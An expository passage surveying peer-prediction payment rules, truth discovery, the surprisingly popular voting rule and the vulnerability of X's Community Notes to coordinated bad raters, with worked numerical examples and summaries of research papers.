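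where the average is a geometric mean. Voters therefore earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the crowd expected.

In a very large honest crowd, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, 80% vote "yes" when that is the correct answer. These voters forecast a "yes" share of 68%, the rest forecast 32%, and the geometric mean of all the forecasts is 58%. Because the actual share is higher than this mean, "yes" is surprisingly common and earns 0.31, while "no" earns −0.62. A voter with a "yes" signal knows only that it is right 80% of the time, so he expects 0.13 from voting "yes" and −0.43 from voting "no". If everyone votes "yes" and forecasts 100%, the actual share matches the forecast and the answer earns nothing.

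The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so the average forecast is too low for the true answer. Voters still need to start with the same beliefs, although the organiser doesn't need to know them. According to *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019), the original version also needs infinitely many participants. Later versions work with small groups but still ask for forecasts. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that such methods will catch on, because forms that ask for beliefs are cumbersome and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

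Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, object to another assumption behind both methods, that everyone who makes the same observation forms the same beliefs. They know of no setting where this is reasonable. Two people may, for example, trust their own eyesight to different degrees. Their alternative requires voters to share beliefs only before they observe anything. Voters may then update as they like, as long as the answer they observed gains more probability, relative to its earlier probability, than any other answer.

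The organiser publishes how often each answer has occurred and pays for a match in inverse proportion to that frequency. In the lopsided example, honest voters say "yes" 74% of the time, so a match on "yes" earns 1/0.74, or 1.35, and a match on "no" earns 3.85. A voter who sees "no" expects to earn 1.48 by voting "no" and 0.83 by voting "yes". Blind agreement can pay more than honesty, but only temporarily. If a crowd suddenly votes "no" on everything, each voter earns 3.85 at first, but this falls towards 1 as the published frequencies catch up, which is less than the 1.17 that honest voters average.

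### Subtracting agreement across different questions

If voters answer several similar questions, the organiser can use their other answers to measure how often they would agree by chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced this idea in 2013. The organiser secretly picks one question that a voter and a peer both answered, and pays the voter 1 if their answers match. The organiser then compares the voter's answer to a second question with the peer's answer to a third, and subtracts 1 if those match.

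In the even-odds example, two honest voters give matching answers 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Voters who always say "yes" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. The table gives a voter's average payment for each combination of strategies.

| | Peer is honest | Peer always votes yes | Peer reverses every vote |
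|---|---|---|---|
| Voter is honest | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Voter always votes yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter reverses every vote | −0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

Blind agreement is still an equilibrium, since a voter can't gain by being honest alone, but it no longer earns more than honesty. The only pattern that matches the 0.18 earned by honesty is for everyone to reverse their votes. Shnayder and colleagues call a method strongly truthful when honesty earns more than every other pattern except relabellings like this one.

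The subtraction also rewards honesty from a voter who sees the less common answer. Suppose "yes" is correct 90% of the time and she sees "no". A peer then votes "yes" 62% of the time on this question and 74% of the time on other questions. "Yes" is less likely here than usual, so "no" is the better vote. The organiser doesn't have to know any of these numbers. However, an honest voter earns only 0.065 points per question on average in this case, about a third as much as with even odds. If looking at a question takes effort worth five cents to a voter, a point must be worth more than 77 cents in this case, compared with 28 cents with even odds.

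These results assume that voters use the same strategy on every question. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies voters who change their strategy as they learn what earns points. In its shorter form of the rule, the organiser subtracts a point when a voter's current vote matches the peer's previous one. If two voters favour the strategies that have earned them the most points so far, and settle on one that is far enough ahead, they end up either both voting honestly or both reversing their votes.

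Feng and colleagues also prove that no such payment rule achieves this for every sensible way of learning, because voters can agree on a fixed sequence of answers. For example, if two voters both answer "yes, no, yes, no", each voter's answer always matches the other's answer to the current question and never matches the other's answer to the previous one, so both earn a full point each time. An organiser can prevent this by giving each voter the questions in a different random order. Voters can still coordinate on an irrelevant feature of the question itself, which a later section discusses.

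### More than two answers

Rewarding exact matches can fail when some answers are similar. Suppose students grade essays as poor, fair or good, and two graders easily recognise a poor essay but often confuse fair with good. The organiser can describe this with the Delta matrix, which has one entry for each pair of grades the two graders could see. The entry is the probability that they see that pair on the same essay, minus the probability that they see it on two unrelated essays.

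| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Fair | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Good | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

If only exact matches count, honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. If they all call both fair and good work "good", they earn 0.28, so they gain by reporting less information. Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades on a large online course platform violated the condition under which exact matching is safe.

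Their Correlated Agreement mechanism treats every pair of answers with a positive Delta entry as a match. Here "fair" and "good" would match each other, and honest graders would earn 0.28. No strategy earns more, because the graders' average payment is always a sum of Delta entries, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Honesty multiplies every positive entry by 1 and every negative entry by 0, which gives the largest possible sum.

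Graders who merge fair with good still earn 0.28, the same as honest graders. The mechanism is informed truthful, which means that no way of reporting earns more than honesty, and honesty earns strictly more than reporting without looking. This is enough for many purposes, though it doesn't penalise every loss of detail.

Two voters and three questions are enough if the organiser knows which entries are positive. This is easy for yes/no questions, because *Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) shows that only exact matches count if voters err independently and each voter's two error rates (voting "no" when the answer is "yes", and the reverse) add up to less than 1. With more than two possible answers, the organiser may have to estimate the signs from the votes. The exact guarantee then holds only as the number of questions goes to infinity, and halving the tolerated shortfall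 takes about four times as many questions.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong found a way to avoid estimating anything. Write the probabilities of each pair of votes in a table:

| | Peer votes yes | Peer votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Voter votes yes | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Voter votes no | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The determinant of this table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. It is zero whenever the two votes are unrelated. A voter who distorts their reports multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. For example, saying "yes" in a quarter of the cases where they saw "no" multiplies it by 0.75.

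The organiser pays an estimate of the determinant squared, which is 0.0081 here. To get it, the organiser splits the shared questions into two groups, tabulates the pairs of votes in each group, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. With four questions, the product averages 0.0324, and dividing by four gives 0.0081. The voter above would earn 56% as much, since 0.75² is 0.56.

Kong calls this mechanism dominantly truthful, meaning that honesty is a best reply to any strategy the peer uses, as long as the peer uses the same one on every question. Under mild conditions, honesty is also strictly better than any other strategy except a relabelling. This is stronger than the guarantee for subtracting agreement, where an honest voter loses 0.18 against a peer who reverses every vote. The determinant mechanism still pays an honest voter 0.0081 against that peer, because reversing the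 votes changes only the determinant's sign, which squaring removes. The mechanism is also informed truthful, and the only belief voters need to share about the questions is that they are similar. It needs two questions for every possible answer, so four for yes/no votes and ten for ratings from one to five.

However, the payment depends heavily on luck. With four questions, an honest pair in the example gets a product of 0 about 92% of the time, 1 about 6% of the time and −1 about 2% of the time. Voters would have to answer many batches of questions before they could see that honesty earned them more.

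Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, reduce this noise by averaging the payment over every possible grouping of the questions. In Kong's version, the payment can change depending on how the organiser groups the questions. Averaging keeps the expected payment the same and gives the smallest possible variance for a fixed number of yes/no questions.

### Limits on every payment rule

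Kong's mechanism leaves a voter indifferent between honesty and reversing every vote. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) prove in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that this is sometimes unavoidable. A payment rule can make honesty strictly the best reply to honest peers, in every situation the organiser thinks possible, only if the organiser could remove the labels from one voter's ballots and work them out again from everyone else's ballots.

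Suppose one voter's answers appear only as A and B, and A usually occurs when peers vote "yes". If the organiser knows that honest voters tend to agree, A must mean "yes". But if this voter might have tastes opposite to everyone else's, A could mean "no", and no payment rule can make honesty strictly better than reversing every answer. For questions of fact, an organiser can often assume that honest voters are better than chance, so the problem is smaller than for questions of taste.

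Their paper also explains why several questions help. For rules that pay for each question separately, the organiser must be able to draw boundaries between the beliefs that different signals produce. With two answers, the boundary is a cut-off for the probability that a peer votes "yes". Voters who saw "yes" must put that probability above the cut-off, and voters who saw "no" must put it below. The organiser can't find this cut-off from a single question, but can find it from the peer's other votes, because the peer's overall rate of "yes" votes always works when signals are positively related. In the even-odds example, the beliefs are 68% and 32% and the cut-off is 50%. In the lopsided example, they are 78% and 62% and the cut-off is 74%.

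Feng and colleagues note that if the whole crowd reverses its votes, the organiser needs one extra piece of information, such as which answer is more common. If both answers are equally likely, that doesn't help, and the organiser would need some verified answers.

Two papers from 2026 settle how many questions are necessary if the organiser makes no assumption about how signals are related. Aznag and colleagues prove that with three or fewer questions, the only rule that never rewards distortion and pays nothing for unrelated votes pays everyone zero on average. With four or five yes/no questions, Kong's determinant rule is the only one that works, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six or more, other rules also work.

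The average payment from k questions is a polynomial of degree at most k in the probabilities of the four pairs of votes. It must be zero whenever the determinant is zero, because the votes are then unrelated, and it can't be negative anywhere, or voters would do better by voting at random. A nonzero polynomial that meets both conditions must contain the square of the determinant as a factor. That square has degree four, so at least four questions are needed. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only three questions because it assumes that signals are positively related. Its average payment is twice the determinant, 0.18 in the example, and would be negative if honest voters tended to disagree.

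The limit of four applies when the organiser fixes the number of questions in advance. Aznag and colleagues also have a rule that draws a random number of questions, fewer than three on average but sometimes many more.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to questions with more possible answers. With n possible answers for each voter, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient. If one voter rates on a five-star scale and the other votes yes or no, any rule that meets the conditions pays the first voter zero on average, however many questions they share.

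With three or more possible answers, honest voters can also earn nothing even though their votes are informative. This happens if what one answer reveals about the peer is a blend of what two others reveal, because the determinant is then zero. Kong proves that every rule of this kind with equal numbers of answers has the same problem. If an organiser worries only about voters who swap labels or vote without looking, four questions are enough for any number of answers.

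### When some voters lie anyway

An honest voter's reward depends on meeting honest peers. Return to subtracting agreement, and suppose a fraction g of the crowd reverses every vote whatever the payments. An honest voter earns 0.18 when the peer is honest and loses 0.18 when the peer is one of the liars, so the average is

0.18 × (1 − 2g).

An honest voter earns 0.108 points when 20% of voters lie, 0.036 when 40% lie, and nothing when half lie. If more than half lie, honest voters lose points and voters who join the liars gain them. Payments can therefore sustain honesty only when most voters are already honest.

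Liars do less harm when they are less organised. If the fraction g always votes "yes", an honest voter earns 0.18 × (1 − g) on average, which stays positive as long as anyone else is honest. Liars who know every correct answer and vote against it do more harm. An honest voter agrees with such a liar only 20% of the time and loses 0.30 on average when compared with one, so honesty earns a positive reward on average only if fewer than 37.5% of the crowd are liars.

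Liu and Wei prove the general condition for Correlated Agreement with yes/no answers. They treat machine-learning classifiers as voters, with each classifier's labels as its ballots. Honesty remains the best reply when

(1 − g)/g > (1 − a* − b*)/(1 − a − b),

where a and b are the honest voters' two error rates, and a* and b* are those of the best possible classifier. If honest voters are as accurate as the best classifier, up to half the crowd can be hostile. In the example, a and b are 0.2, and if a perfect classifier is possible the limit is again 37.5%.

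They also tested the method in a simulation where 30% of participants were hostile. On handwritten digits, the more a classifier misreported, the lower its score. On small photographs the scores fell less steadily, because the honest classifiers were less accurate and a false label more often happened to match a wrong reference label.

Under the determinant mechanism, honest voters earn the same whether their peer votes honestly or always reverses, so the mechanism seems to avoid the 50% limit. But a voter who always reverses also earns the same as an honest voter, so the payments give someone who wants to reverse their votes no reason to stop.

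### Turning payments into a reputation

Kong points out that every peer-prediction payment can also measure how good a voter's information is. An organiser can average each voter's payments and use the result to weight their next vote.

Suppose honest peers have a reliability of 0.8 and a voter has a reliability of p. With even odds and subtracted agreement, the voter's average score is 0.6 × (p − ½). A coin flipper averages 0, while voters with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.06, 0.18 and 0.24. Truth discovery uses this same excess agreement to estimate reliability, so the organiser can convert the score into a log-odds weight and also pay voters for it, which gives them a reason to be honest.

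Accurate scores take many questions. After 100 questions, luck typically moves a voter's average by about 0.07. A hundred questions are enough to tell most voters who are right 80% of the time from coin flippers, but telling an 80% voter from a 90% voter takes about a thousand.

Liu and Wei prove that more accurate voters earn higher expected scores if "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, errors are independent and signals are positively related. When one answer is more likely to be correct, a more accurate voter can score lower, because the score measures how informative voters are rather than how often they are right. For example, if "yes" is correct 90% of the time, someone who always votes "yes" is right 90% of the time but scores zero, while an honest voter with 80% accuracy scores 0.065.

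A voter who is right with probability p has an expected determinant score proportional to (2p − 1)², so a voter who is right 20% of the time scores as well as one who is right 80% of the time. An organiser who used these scores as reputations would give a habitual liar a high reputation. To avoid this, the organiser would have to check separately whether each voter tends to agree or disagree with the others.

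Converting points into influence can also weaken the incentive to be honest. The guarantees assume that every point is worth the same to the voter. Under the log-odds formula, raising a score from 0.06 to 0.12 adds 0.44 to a voter's weight, while raising it from 0.18 to 0.24 adds 0.81. A voter who cares about influence may therefore prefer a risky strategy with a chance of a very high score, even if it lowers their average score. A cash payment or separate prize that grows in proportion to points would avoid this, but voters would still care about their weights.

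### When voters know more than the ballot can express

The examples above all assume that a voter's signal is either "yes" or "no", but real impressions come in degrees. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this mismatch undermines many of the guarantees.

In their model, each grader's impression of an essay is a number, equal to the essay's quality plus the grader's personal error. Quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The organiser asks graders to report "high" if their impression is above some threshold and "low" otherwise.

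Suppose the organiser pays for plain agreement and sets the threshold at 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but she believes there is only a 48% chance that a peer will say "high", so she expects to earn more by saying "low". If graders near the threshold all do this, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13. Graders just above 0.13 then face the same incentive, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone says "low" about everything. A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but even a tiny disturbance makes it drift up or down in the same way.

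Subtracting agreement across questions prevents the collapse but doesn't let the organiser choose the standard. Suppose a strict teacher sets the threshold at 1, so that about 24% of essays deserve a "high" grade. A grader whose impression is just below 1 expects a peer to say "high" with probability 34%. That is above the usual 24%, so she gains by saying "high" too. The threshold graders use drifts down and settles at 0, whatever the teacher asked for. Their votes remain informative, but a teacher who takes "high" to mean above 1 will misread them.

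Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for the determinant mechanism and for a version of Bayesian Truth Serum designed for small groups. In a vote on whether an app is malware, this drift could move the line between suspicious and dangerous even if no one means to deceive.

Their remedy is to collect finer-grained answers than the organiser needs. Graders choose among low, medium and high. The organiser pays them by Correlated Agreement and only afterwards decides whether "medium" counts as low or high. Adjusting which pairs of answers count as matches gives the organiser more stable thresholds to choose from.

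In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Yu (2026) instead asks each voter to rank a set of items. The voter's payment depends on how many pairs of items the voter and a peer put in the same order. If one voter ranks three apps A, B, C from most to least suspicious and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs out of three. Because voters only rank the apps, they don't need to agree on where "suspicious" begins.

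Yu proves that under a broad class of models honesty is stochastically dominant, meaning that an honest voter is at least as likely as a dishonest one to earn any given amount or more. This result also covers voters who dislike risk, whereas guarantees about average payments do not. But a ranking shows only which app is the most suspicious, and the organiser may need to know whether any of them is malware.

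## Does agreement track the truth?

Truth discovery treats agreement between voters as a sign of reliability, and peer prediction rewards it. Without verified answers, both methods need agreement among honest, independent voters to outweigh every other pattern of agreement in the ballots. This may hold when voters are strangers with nothing in common except the truth, but it may fail if they share a misconception or a political loyalty, or coordinate their answers in a group chat.

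### One set of ballots, two explanations

Suppose five people answer a long list of yes/no questions. Two are honest and are each right 90% of the time, independently. The other three know every answer and always vote the reverse. The ballots have two explanations:

| | True explanation | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the two honest voters | 90% | 10% |
| Reliability of the three liars | 0% | 100% |
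| Average reliability | 36% | 64% |
| Correct answers | as they are | all reversed |

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the ballots fit two explanations equally well, however many questions there are. One is the truth, and the other reverses every correct answer and swaps each voter's accuracy and error rates. The usual assumption is that voters are right more than half the time on average. If they are wrong more than half the time, this assumption selects the reversed answers.

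The EM algorithm for the Dawid-Skene model also rates the liars as more accurate than the honest voters. If it starts from vote shares, its first accuracy estimates are about 0.64 for each liar and 0.42 for each honest voter. Later rounds move these to 1 and 0.1. The organiser then counts honest ballots as votes for the opposite answer, gets every question wrong and is almost certain of every result. Peer prediction makes things worse by rewarding the liars. After it subtracts agreement across different questions, each liar gains an average of 0.05 points per question and each honest voter loses 0.22.

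A few verified answers would expose the three liars. Without verified answers, the organiser has to assume there is no such group of liars. The group doesn't always need to be a majority, since the six colluders outvoted a thousand honest voters.

### Honest voters who make the same mistakes

Honest people can produce misleading agreement too. The correlation between two voters' errors, ρ, is 0 if one voter's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With N voters of reliability p, the variance of the share of correct votes is

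p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, this never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many people vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the equivalent number of independent voters, using results by Boland and Ladha:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth 9.9 independent ones. A million are worth 10.

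Even a correlation of 0.1 between voters' errors can make a large majority only slightly more accurate than a small group of independent voters, and it can arise without anyone lying. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, and one question in five is misleading. Their average reliability is 62%, and the correlation is about 0.11. The majority of a thousand such voters is almost always right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time overall. A majority of nine independent voters with the same average reliability would be right 77% of the time.

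The error in the organiser's confidence is much larger. Suppose the vote splits 700 to 300. If the organiser treats the thousand voters as independent, the log-odds formula gives odds of about 10^85 to 1 in favour of the majority. The correct odds are 4 to 1, because four out of five such splits come from ordinary questions.

Repeated runs of one language model are an extreme case of voters who make the same mistakes. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models the profiles of survey respondents and asked them, five times per person, to predict how that person had voted in three US presidential elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast the same vote in all five runs for 99.3–99.6% of people, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so for 84–90%. For the 2020 election, both models' predictions were right about 85% of the time. Taking a majority over the five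 runs did not significantly change the largest error for any racial or ethnic group, because the models repeated their mistakes. Five runs of Claude therefore provide little more information than one.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares models on rough numerical estimates and finds that two models' average errors on each question correlate at 0.83. Measures less sensitive to extreme questions still give about 0.65. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

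One remedy is to count similar voters as a group. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives each family of related models a single vote, so that a large family can't win just by having more members. But the organiser has to know which voters belong together. On the numerical estimates, models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

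Correlated errors do less harm when voters who are wrong give different answers. If 40% of voters give the right number and the rest split evenly among ten wrong ones, the right number wins with 40% against 6% for each wrong number. *Multi-agent Scaling* gives this as a reason why voting can work on mathematics problems even when most voters are wrong. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all the voters who get it wrong agree with each other.

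### The surprisingly popular rule

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg are outvoted.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each voter for an answer and a prediction of how others will vote. The organiser then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. The Bayesian Truth Serum uses the same idea to pay voters rather than to choose an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy's method needs only one question, so the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's record.

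The argument compares two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say so. In the other, it isn't, and 60% still say it is. Voters know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two invented questions, whose results for ideally rational voters are as follows:

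| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and the confidences are identical, so any method that uses only those must get one of the two questions wrong.

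Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, asking students about state capitals, dermatologists about skin lesions, art professionals and students about the prices of paintings, and online workers about general knowledge. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority. It cut errors by 48% on the state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close to an even split, which gave the rule little information.

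The art results show how the surprisingly popular rule corrects a shared bias. Everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare and so leans towards a low price. An average professional correctly called a $100,000 painting expensive about 30% of the time, and the professionals' majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

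An organiser would probably see smaller gains on ordinary questions. Every state-capital question asked whether the state's largest city was its capital, which invites the mistake the rule corrects. Prelec and colleagues also chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. In a later test with 100 online participants, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* found that the rule beat media experts and a statistical model, but called the results exploratory and in need of replication.

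Rankings are harder because there are so many possible answers. Ten items can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and nobody can predict what percentage of voters will choose each one. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that much simpler predictions, such as which item most people will put first, are enough to improve on ordinary voting methods.

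A large crowd can find the right ranking even if only a small minority are experts, provided those experts are accurate enough. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) gives a condition that guarantees this for a crowd with two groups, experts and everyone else. Suppose voters rank four items, and experts get the exact order right 74% of the time while everyone else does so 6% of the time, barely better than guessing. The condition then guarantees the right ranking in a large crowd if just over 7% of voters are experts. If experts are right only 39% of the time, the condition gives no guarantee when they are a minority.

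Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, tested this on 1,152 people who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Each person saw four or five items at a time, and the organiser had to reconstruct a ranking of up to fifty. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best-known voting rules scored 0.13 (Copeland) and 0.40 (Maximin) when there were fifty items and people fully ranked each small group they saw. Adding predictions raised these scores to 0.54 and 0.62. The largest gain, from 0.08 to 0.85, is less impressive because people voted by naming their top three in no order but predicted a full ranking, so the predictions supplied information that the votes lacked.

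The people in all these tests had no reason to care which answer won. Someone who does care can vote for the wrong answer and predict that almost nobody else will, which makes it look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues warn about this themselves. Suppose 90% of honest voters correctly say "yes" and, on average, honest voters predict that 85% of the crowd will say "yes". Attackers who vote "no" and predict 100% "yes" can reverse the result if they make up 5% of the crowd. They would need 6% if the organiser could ignore their predictions, and about 45% under simple majority voting.

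Prelec and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian Truth Serum to pay people for honest predictions. In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) look for a rule that needs no payments. Their example is a department deciding whether to hire someone. Some members always want to hire, some never do, and the rest want to hire only if the candidate is good. They design a questionnaire for which honest answers are an equilibrium that no coalition can gain by leaving. In that equilibrium, the rule very probably selects what the majority would want if they knew the facts.

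This only works if everyone knows how many people are in each camp, and Schoenebeck and Tao prove that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. People could plausibly have it in a university department, but not on a website where anyone can vote. The rule also gives a majority what it wants even if that majority doesn't care about the facts.

### Community Notes

X's Community Notes deals with shared bias differently, by giving little credit for agreement among people who usually agree. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how well this works when some raters act in bad faith.

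Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last two numbers, f_u and f_n, place the rater and the note on a single scale that mostly corresponds to political leaning. The algorithm chooses all these numbers to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values.

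Suppose μ is 0.17, a rater's generosity is 0.10 and a note's helpfulness is 0.25. If the rater is at 0.6 on the political scale and the note is at 0.8, the product of their positions adds 0.48 and the predicted rating is 1. For a rater at −0.6, the predicted rating is only 0.04. The first rater's praise is predictable, so it provides little information about the note. If the second rater also finds the note helpful, the algorithm has to raise its estimate of the note's helpfulness. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness, i_n, is above 0.4 and its political position, f_n, is between −0.5 and 0.5.

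The algorithm also filters out raters when fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual status. This step has the familiar weakness of scoring voters against the declared result.

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note was. In an easy test, with 2,000 honest raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as thinly and unevenly as on X, it failed to publish roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes, even though every rater was still honest.

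Next, they added bad raters, who rate normally until they see a note helpful enough to publish, then give it a low rating. The table shows when the algorithm failed.

| Share of bad raters | What they mark down | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% | Every helpful note | All helpful notes suppressed |
| Over 20% | Helpful notes, about 70% of the time | All helpful notes suppressed |
| About 20% | Only helpful notes from one political side | All of that side's helpful notes suppressed, the other side's unaffected |
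| 5–19%, depending on conditions | Only helpful notes from one political side | 90% of that side's helpful notes suppressed |

In the first three cases, all or nearly all of the notes that the algorithm still published from the affected group were ones it should have rejected. The thresholds in the last row vary because the attack was easier when raters were more polarised, and when they rated mostly their own side's notes or mostly the other side's.

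The filter removed most bad raters while they were rare. When their share neared 12%, they began to change the outcomes the filter checked ratings against, so their ratings matched and they passed. When bad raters targeted one side, most of the people the filter removed were honest. Switching the filter off made little difference to that attack.

The simulated bad raters recognise helpful notes perfectly and never stop rating, so these percentages don't estimate how many liars it would take to defeat the real system. In X's data from June 2025, 12% of raters would be about 138,000 people. An attack on a single note needs far fewer, because people choose which notes to rate. The Telegram appeals that Columbia Journalism Review described were attempts at this kind of attack.

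The simulation also makes the task easier for the algorithm because honest raters differ along only one political dimension, as the algorithm assumes. Real disagreements are more complicated, so Truong and colleagues call the simulation the most basic test that the algorithm should pass.

Their count of bad notes also needs care because it includes published notes that fall just short of the threshold, even if they are accurate and useful. With no bad raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that deserved publication. When 25% of raters targeted one side, the published notes from that side were 55% less helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Published notes can therefore be very good, at least on that topic, but this result doesn't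 show how many good notes were never published.

### Replies and changes since 2025

The closest work to a reply is *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team. It studied the opposite attack, in which a coalition promotes a poor note by faking agreement across the political divide. For the core model alone, it found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. None of the notes that the model already rated as clearly unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

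Selvam and colleagues stress that X has other safeguards around this model. It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires helpful ratings from both sides. X has also added a safeguard that uses ratings it requests from a sample of contributors. If a note's score from these ratings differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't publish the note.

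Sampling is a good response to coordinated promotion, because a coalition can't choose when X asks its members to rate a note. If X asks 1% of contributors, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts. But blocking suspicious notes doesn't restore good notes that a coalition has marked down, and the suppression of good notes was the main problem in Truong and colleagues' study. Selvam and colleagues calculate how much harder sampling makes an attack, but don't report how many real attacks it has stopped.

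*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes weighting raters by an estimate of how well their ratings follow note quality. The current model adjusts for political leaning but otherwise counts raters equally. On real ratings of popular notes, the new model matched the current one's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. On simulated data, a good rater scored higher than a bad one more than 94% of the time. But like other truth discovery methods, the new model estimates raters and notes together from the ratings, so a large enough coalition could still define what counts as quality.

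Many good notes remain unpublished even without an attack. Laprevotte calculates that the core model in effect gives every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. To reach the threshold of 0.40, a note with nine real ratings therefore needs an average of 0.80, adjusted for who the raters are, while a note with ninety needs only 0.44. About a third of the 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other test in his reconstruction of the model had a high enough average but too few ratings.

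This caution protects against small groups of liars, but it also means that one more mildly favourable rating can lower a note's score from just above the threshold to below it. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

Laprevotte suggests publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X has already published. On ratings from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 others. Raters whom X had sampled judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. But because the rule uses past decisions as its standard, if a coalition got weak notes published, later notes could pass by comparison with them.

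### How to find out in a particular case

An organiser can test whether agreement tracks the truth by checking a random sample of results against verified answers. Checking a hundred questions is enough to measure an accuracy of about 80% to within eight percentage points. If the scheme assigns 99% confidence to results that are right only 80% of the time, its voters are probably making the same mistakes.

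The organiser can also count how often two voters are both wrong on the same checked question. In the example with misleading questions, this happens 17% of the time, compared with 14% if their errors were independent. This gap is enough to make a thousand voters only as useful as nine independent ones, but it is so small that the organiser needs many more than a hundred checked questions to measure it.

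The most useful evidence about Community Notes would be independent verdicts on a random sample of proposed notes, including those X never published. Truong and colleagues add that a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published could reveal an organised campaign. Someone would have to classify the notes by side independently, because a campaign can also distort the algorithm's estimate of each note's side.

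A random sample is much better at finding common mistakes than rare lies. If a coalition rigs 50 results out of 10,000, a check of 100 random results has only a 39% chance of including any of them. The organiser should therefore also check the questions where a coalition would gain the most from a false result.

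## Can a liar earn a good reputation and then spend it?

Even a reputation built entirely on verified answers reflects only past votes. It predicts the next vote if the voter behaves consistently, but a liar can choose when to lie. Defenders of reputation-weighted voting can reply that the liar has to help first, since only correct votes earn a good score. The dispute is whether that help makes up for the later harm.

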